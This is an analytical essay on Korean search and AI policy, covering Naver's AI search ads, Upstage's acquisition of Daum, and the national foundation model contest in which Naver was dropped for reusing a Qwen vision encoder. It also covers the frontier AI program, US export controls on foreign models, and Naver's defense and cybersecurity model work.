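Naver could lose many questions to chatbots and still do well if it kept the ones that lead to a purchase. Its results for ads in AI Briefing are encouraging. Choi told investors on 7 August that these ads brought in 30% more per click than ordinary search ads and that people clicked on them over 30% more often. Clicks on them were also more than three times as likely to lead to a purchase, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버, 2분기 매출 '역대 최대' 3조3888억원⋯AI 투자로 영업익 5203억원 '감소'*. If the first two figures describe the same ads, Naver earned about 69% more each time it showed one (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69).

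These figures are early and come from Naver itself, which formally launched the ads only in late July. Naver also chooses which queries get an AI summary and an ad. If it started with queries from people who were ready to buy, those ads would have done better in any format. Total advertising revenue is a less favorable measure. It rose 7.5% year on year in the second quarter, though that figure mostly predates the launch.

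Keeping users is also expensive. Naver's revenue grew 10.7% in the third quarter, but its operating profit fell 20.9%. The chief financial officer attributed this to spending on infrastructure, sports rights and marketing, so AI accounts for only part of the fall.

### Upstage's purchase of Daum

Upstage, a Korean startup, had developed a language model called Solar but had few ordinary users. In January 2026 it signed a preliminary agreement with Kakao to acquire AXZ, which runs the portal Daum. The Investor (2026) reported that investment bankers valued the deal at about 200 billion won, or $140 million. The companies completed it on 7 May, but MLex's *South Korean AI startup Upstage finalizes Daum acquisition, merger review expected* (2026) reported that regulators were still expected to examine the merger.

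Upstage paid in its own shares. Digital Today reported an industry estimate that Kakao would receive 15 to 25% of the startup. Upstage's last funding round had valued it at 740 billion won, and at that price 200 billion won in new shares would be about 21% of the company.

Upstage wanted Daum for both its text and its users. Daum's forums and its blog service, Tistory, hold nearly three decades of Korean writing, which Upstage plans to train Solar on after removing personal details. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said the purchase would let more people "naturally and easily experience AI". An Upstage representative quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Pursuing an AI-Based Conversational Platform* said that spreading AI nationwide requires a platform, and compared the plan to Google's search engine rather than to Naver's portal. By June, Upstage was presenting Daum as a way to gain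 a large user base and increase use of its AI, according to 유.

Naver's text is likely to be worth more than its users, at least at first. *AI reshapes Korea's search market as Naver surges and Daum plots comeback* (Park, 2026) reports that Daum's share of search fell from 2.94% in 2025 to about 1% by June 2026. Daum was once Korea's dominant portal, but its forums, blogs and news did not keep its users. This is a reason to doubt that Naver's will be enough on their own to keep its users.

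On 1 July Upstage began a trial of AI summaries in Daum's search results, covering six subject areas including finance, entertainment and health. Park had reported that a conversational mode would also launch in July, but Upstage now promised it by the end of the year. Two weeks later Upstage announced that Daum's AI service would run on chips from the Korean company FuriosaAI (유, 2026, *업스테이지·다음·퓨리오사AI 뭉쳤다···국산 '풀스택 소버린 AI' 첫 상용화*). The chips, model and portal would then all be Korean, which goes further toward sovereign AI than a Korean portal running a foreign model. However, Upstage still has to win back the people who left Daum.

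## What the state did for search and what it does for AI

Upstage gets processors and training data from the Korean government as one of three teams left in a state contest to build a national AI model. Naver had no comparable help when it took the lead in search in 2003. But the government did affect the search market by backing a national broadband network and limiting what Google could do with Korean maps.

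### Broadband and maps

President Kim Dae-jung promoted very fast broadband in the late 1990s. The Star's *Korea kicks off AI Squid Game* (2026) places this in a tradition of state-led projects that includes the Seoul–Busan highway of 1968. According to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), cheap, fast internet made Korea's local search industry possible. It must have helped Knowledge iN, which needed many people online to ask and answer questions. But Yahoo, Daum and Google could reach the same households, so broadband explains the size of the market better than it explains Naver's lead.

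The rule on maps did favor Korean companies. In 2007 and again in 2016, Google asked to export map data at a scale of 1:5,000, where one centimeter stands for 50 meters. The government refused both times, citing security and the unresolved conflict with North Korea. Korea never banned Google Maps (The Jakarta Post, 2026), but without this data Google could not offer turn-by-turn directions for driving or walking. Naver's maps use data at the same scale, which the state spends 150 billion won a year producing, according to a mapping-company official quoted in The Investor's *Approval mandates removal of coordinates and domestic processing, easing US tariff tension*.

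The rule cannot explain how Naver took the lead, because Naver already had more than 77% of searches in the year of Google's first request. Google's share grew to about 31% while the rule was in force. The rule probably helped Naver most with local questions, such as how to get from a bus terminal to a fish market. About 70% of people who used map apps in February 2025 used Naver Map, though it's hard to tell how much that led them to search on Naver.

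In February 2026 the government approved Google's third request, with conditions. For example, a local partner must process the raw data on servers in Korea, and Google must obscure military sites in its images. The Investor attributes the decision to American trade pressure, including a threatened 25% tariff, rather than to any change in the security debate. Naver and other Korean map companies had objected that Google could copy their services without matching their investment. Rules against foreign AI services would probably meet the same pressure from Washington, and so far the government has mostly funded Korean AI services instead.

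### Ha Jung-woo's move from Naver to government

In June 2025 President Lee Jae-myung appointed Ha Jung-woo to a new post, senior presidential secretary for AI. Ha had spent nine years in Naver's AI division and led the development of its Korean language model. According to The Korea Times (2025), he had argued in lectures that the state should secure AI processors for Korean companies, which would release their models openly in return. The government's model contest, launched that month, works in much the same way.

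The president's chief of staff said in The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Twin Engines" Ha Jungwoo and Bae Kyunghoon* that the president hoped Ha's experience at Naver "will be reflected in national policy", but did not mention search. No official seems to be on record citing Naver's success against Google as a reason for the policy. The documented statements on this come from Naver's Lee Hae-jin and its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon. President Lee prefers to compare AI with roads and broadband, and has promised an "AI Highway" of computing power, data and 6G networks.

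Ha ran for parliament in 2026 and lost. He then became standing vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, a post with the rank of minister.

### The national foundation model project

Fifteen groups of companies entered the government's contest to build a foundation model, a large general model on which many products are built. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five groups, led by Naver Cloud (Naver's cloud and AI subsidiary), LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI (part of the games company NCSoft). The models were supposed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. Every six months or so, judges would score the teams and drop the weakest, until two were left. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a review by ten experts for 35 and user testing for 25.

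Kan and colleagues report that for the first round, the government rented processors equal to about 3,000 Nvidia H100s from Naver and SK Telecom and lent them to the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly paid to Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use. Knowledge iN had helped Naver because its rivals could not use it. Giving Naver's AI rivals Korean material too must have reduced the advantage of Naver's own archive.

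Kan and colleagues put the contest's total budget at about $350 million. OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) describes a separate purchase of 13,000 processors for Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to host, and the 1.46 trillion won figure that also circulates seems to be for that purchase.

### Alibaba's encoder in Naver's model

Naver entered HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, which accepts text, images and sound. A separate network, called a vision encoder, turns each image into numbers that the language model can process. The encoder's weights, which are values set during training, determine what it picks out in a picture. Naver took its encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models.

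Shortly before the first evaluation, an analysis posted to a developer community found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the two encoders' weights, as Lee Seungwon (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reported. This measure treats the two sets of weights as long lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates:

a · b / (|a| |b|)

The result is 100% if one list is a positive multiple of the other. For two encoders that started from different random numbers, it would normally be close to zero.

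The measure can mislead for some kinds of weights. A rival had just accused Upstage of copying a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air, because the weights in certain layers were very similar. These layers rescale the signals inside a network, and their weights usually start at 1, so the weights can look alike without copying. Upstage showed its training logs and earlier versions of its model to prove that it had started from random numbers, and the accuser apologized. Naver, however, confirmed that its encoder came from Qwen.

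On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated both Naver Cloud and NC AI, although it had planned to drop only one team. NC AI fell short on benchmarks. Naver passed them but failed the originality test, according to Digital Today. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

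Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, gave the reasons at a briefing, which Inven Global published in translation in *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Teams could use open-source software and even outside encoders, but had to reset the weights and retrain them. Naver stated in its technical report that it had used the weights of its video and audio encoders unchanged. Ryu said teams should train the weights themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

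Naver replied that it had developed the language and reasoning part of the model entirely by itself. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said it had chosen Qwen's for efficiency and compatibility. It also said it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. The ministry disregarded this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply.

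Accounts differ on whether Naver changed the encoder. Lee Seungwon reports that Naver described it as fine-tuned, meaning given some further training, while the ministry relied on the statement in the technical report. A similarity just below 100% could result from light retraining or from comparing the encoder with a slightly different version of Qwen. Either way, Naver did not meet the ministry's minimum requirement of starting from random weights.

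Kan and colleagues argue that the rules were unclear and that the government settled them only after the teams had submitted their models. Ryu said the guidelines contained examples and that Naver had not asked about the encoders in advance. But he also promised more specific criteria for the next round, which suggests the first ones were somewhat unclear.

Professors disagreed about whether the ministry was using the right test. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University told Digital Today that the project must not risk technological dependence. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University thought the right to modify and operate a model mattered more than building every part from scratch. Naver would probably have met his standard, since the ministry accepted that the encoders had no licensing problem.

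This depends on whether sovereign AI means being able to build a model or only to run one. Naver could presumably have kept running its copy of the encoder whatever Alibaba did next. But if Alibaba had stopped releasing new encoders, Naver would have had to train the next one itself, and its contest entry was no evidence that it could.

### The contest without Naver

The ministry gave the vacant place to Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people. On 18 August it eliminated Motif too, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

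Motif's model came last with both the experts and the test users, even though it had the best benchmark scores of the four and Kan and colleagues considered it the best open-weight model from outside China. The users knew whose model they were testing, which may have helped the better-known companies. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, a former head of LG AI Research, said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

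Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent only about $15 million on computing for its model, including experiments. Motif had no portal and no archive comparable to Naver's, so neither seems necessary for building a strong model. The ministry plans to choose two finalists from the remaining teams in February 2027, slightly later than it first intended.

### The frontier program

By the autumn of 2026 the government doubted that the contest alone could produce a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world. Officials said the competition had changed after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April. They now plan to start a second program in March 2027, with about ten times the contest's budget.

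| | National foundation model project | Frontier program |
|---|---|---|
| State funding | about $350 million | 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) |
| Processors | about 1,000 for each finalist | 10,000 |
| Form of support | processors, data and help with recruitment | equity investment |
| Target | 95% of leading models' performance | close to China's best open-weight models |

The plan sets aside 3.9 trillion won for Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The processor budget works out to 390 million won per processor, so it presumably also covers other equipment or running costs. Private investors must match the state's money. Ryu said it would be unrealistic to aim to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

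The government first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists. Bae told parliament in October that giving so many processors to particular companies could look like favoritism, so the ministry chose an open call. The lawmaker Park Jeong-ha still worried that the result would be a privileged company with 16 trillion won in capital, 11 trillion of it private (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*).

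The ministry planned to open the call as soon as parliament passed the 2027 budget and to pick recipients around February (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). On 3 December, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) put the government's AI spending at 9.4 trillion won. People in industry and universities also want the state to be an early customer for Korean AI.

Naver's search engine needed neither this much public money nor the state as a customer. Its users wrote much of its content without pay. A frontier model needs far more money before anyone can use it, and its developer has to spend heavily again when rivals improve. In Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University similarly said that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He wants the government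 to define the program's goals and avoid paying twice for data.

Lee Seong-yeob, who had supported the ministry's decision on Naver, doubts that Korea needs both programs. If the frontier program succeeds, he expects companies and public bodies to use its model rather than the contest winners'. Bae answers that industry also needs models suited to particular fields, with attention to cost, speed and security. That is true, but developers can often make a small model from a large one, as Naver did with SEED 0.5B, so they might be able to make many of the smaller models from a successful frontier model.

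### Access that another government can cut off

Ha's argument for a national model doesn't depend on the search analogy. On 12 June 2026 the American government barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains. The company believed officials were concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified withdrawing the model.

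The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Ha warned that such controls could return at any time and that unequal access to leading models "could cause gaps in national capabilities" (The Korea Times, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

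For this purpose a Korean model has to be good enough to use when a foreign one becomes unavailable, but it does not have to win the market. In June that was a fairly high standard, because Anthropic's other models and those of other American companies were still available. A Korean model would have helped only with tasks it did better than all of these, although a wider order could have cut them off too.

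Downloading a foreign open-weight model is a cheaper precaution, since its developer cannot switch off a copy that a Korean company runs itself. Kan and colleagues object that the licenses are becoming more restrictive and that developers may stop releasing new models. Their objection is probably the best defense of Ryu's target. A Korean model as good as the best Chinese ones would add little at first, but Korea could keep improving it if the Chinese releases stopped.

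The Korean model would still depend on American processors, and Washington could restrict those as well. Processors already in Korea would keep working, but the next generation might not arrive. Korea's own AI chip companies, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, remain behind Nvidia in scale, software and availability, according to Kan and colleagues.

### Naver's defense and cybersecurity work

After its elimination, Naver pursued more work for customers who care a great deal about Korean control. It is developing a defense model with the aircraft maker Korea Aerospace Industries and supplies AI to a group led by Hanwha Systems that is developing a military command system (남, 2026, *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*). In June, Naver released a small model that can run on drones and tactical vehicles (이, 2026, *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?…네이버, 모델 개발 전략 다변화*). NC AI has also turned to the military market, where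 Lee Gyu-lee says security and control of data matter most (2026, *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*).

In September the science ministry chose a group led by Naver Cloud over one led by SK Telecom to build a national cybersecurity model. The state will lend the group up to 256 Nvidia processors for ten months, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Naver is committing 4,000 of its own, worth about 200 billion won, and this time it will train its model from scratch.

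Naver's model will focus on defense, while a partner model from LG AI Research looks for weaknesses to attack. The plan is to improve each by testing it against the other. 장 (2026), in *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"*, reports that Naver has gathered about 830 terabytes of raw security data. Naver also wants to train the model on records of how experts solved real security problems, which are hard to find online and are perhaps the closest thing in this project to Knowledge iN.

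Most of Naver's search users could freely switch to Google, but a military customer may have to reject a foreign model however good it is. Defense contracts could therefore keep Korean models in business without showing that they can hold an open market.

Naver depends on Nvidia for more than processors. In June 2026 it announced plans to improve HyperCLOVA X with Nvidia's open Nemotron models and to do joint research on training. 김미정 (2026) reported in *네이버, 엔비디아 기술로 AI 고도화…"모델 독자성 유지 관건"* that an unnamed person in the Korean AI industry said this could weaken Naver's own technology and asked who would own the resulting weights. Naver lost its place in the contest because of a Chinese encoder and may now rely more on American models.

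### Domestic services that lost

Naver's success is weak evidence of how often domestic companies hold off foreign ones, because the failures attract less attention. Cyworld was Korea's leading social network in the mid-2000s. It held its members' photos and connections to friends, and many young Koreans used it habitually, but it lost most of its members as Facebook and other services grew. Daum also declined, despite its forums and blogs. In Europe, the French and German governments announced a search project called Quaero in 2005. Germany soon left, and Quaero never became a serious rival to Google.

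Korean developers already build mostly on foreign AI models. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that Korean developers published 1,845 models on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026. They built 49.3% of these on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on Korean ones. The report behind these figures cites low cost and adaptability as reasons for choosing Chinese models. The figures don't measure how much people use the published models. Still, these developers could download Korean and foreign models and compare them directly, whereas someone using Google in 2007 could not see Naver's answers.
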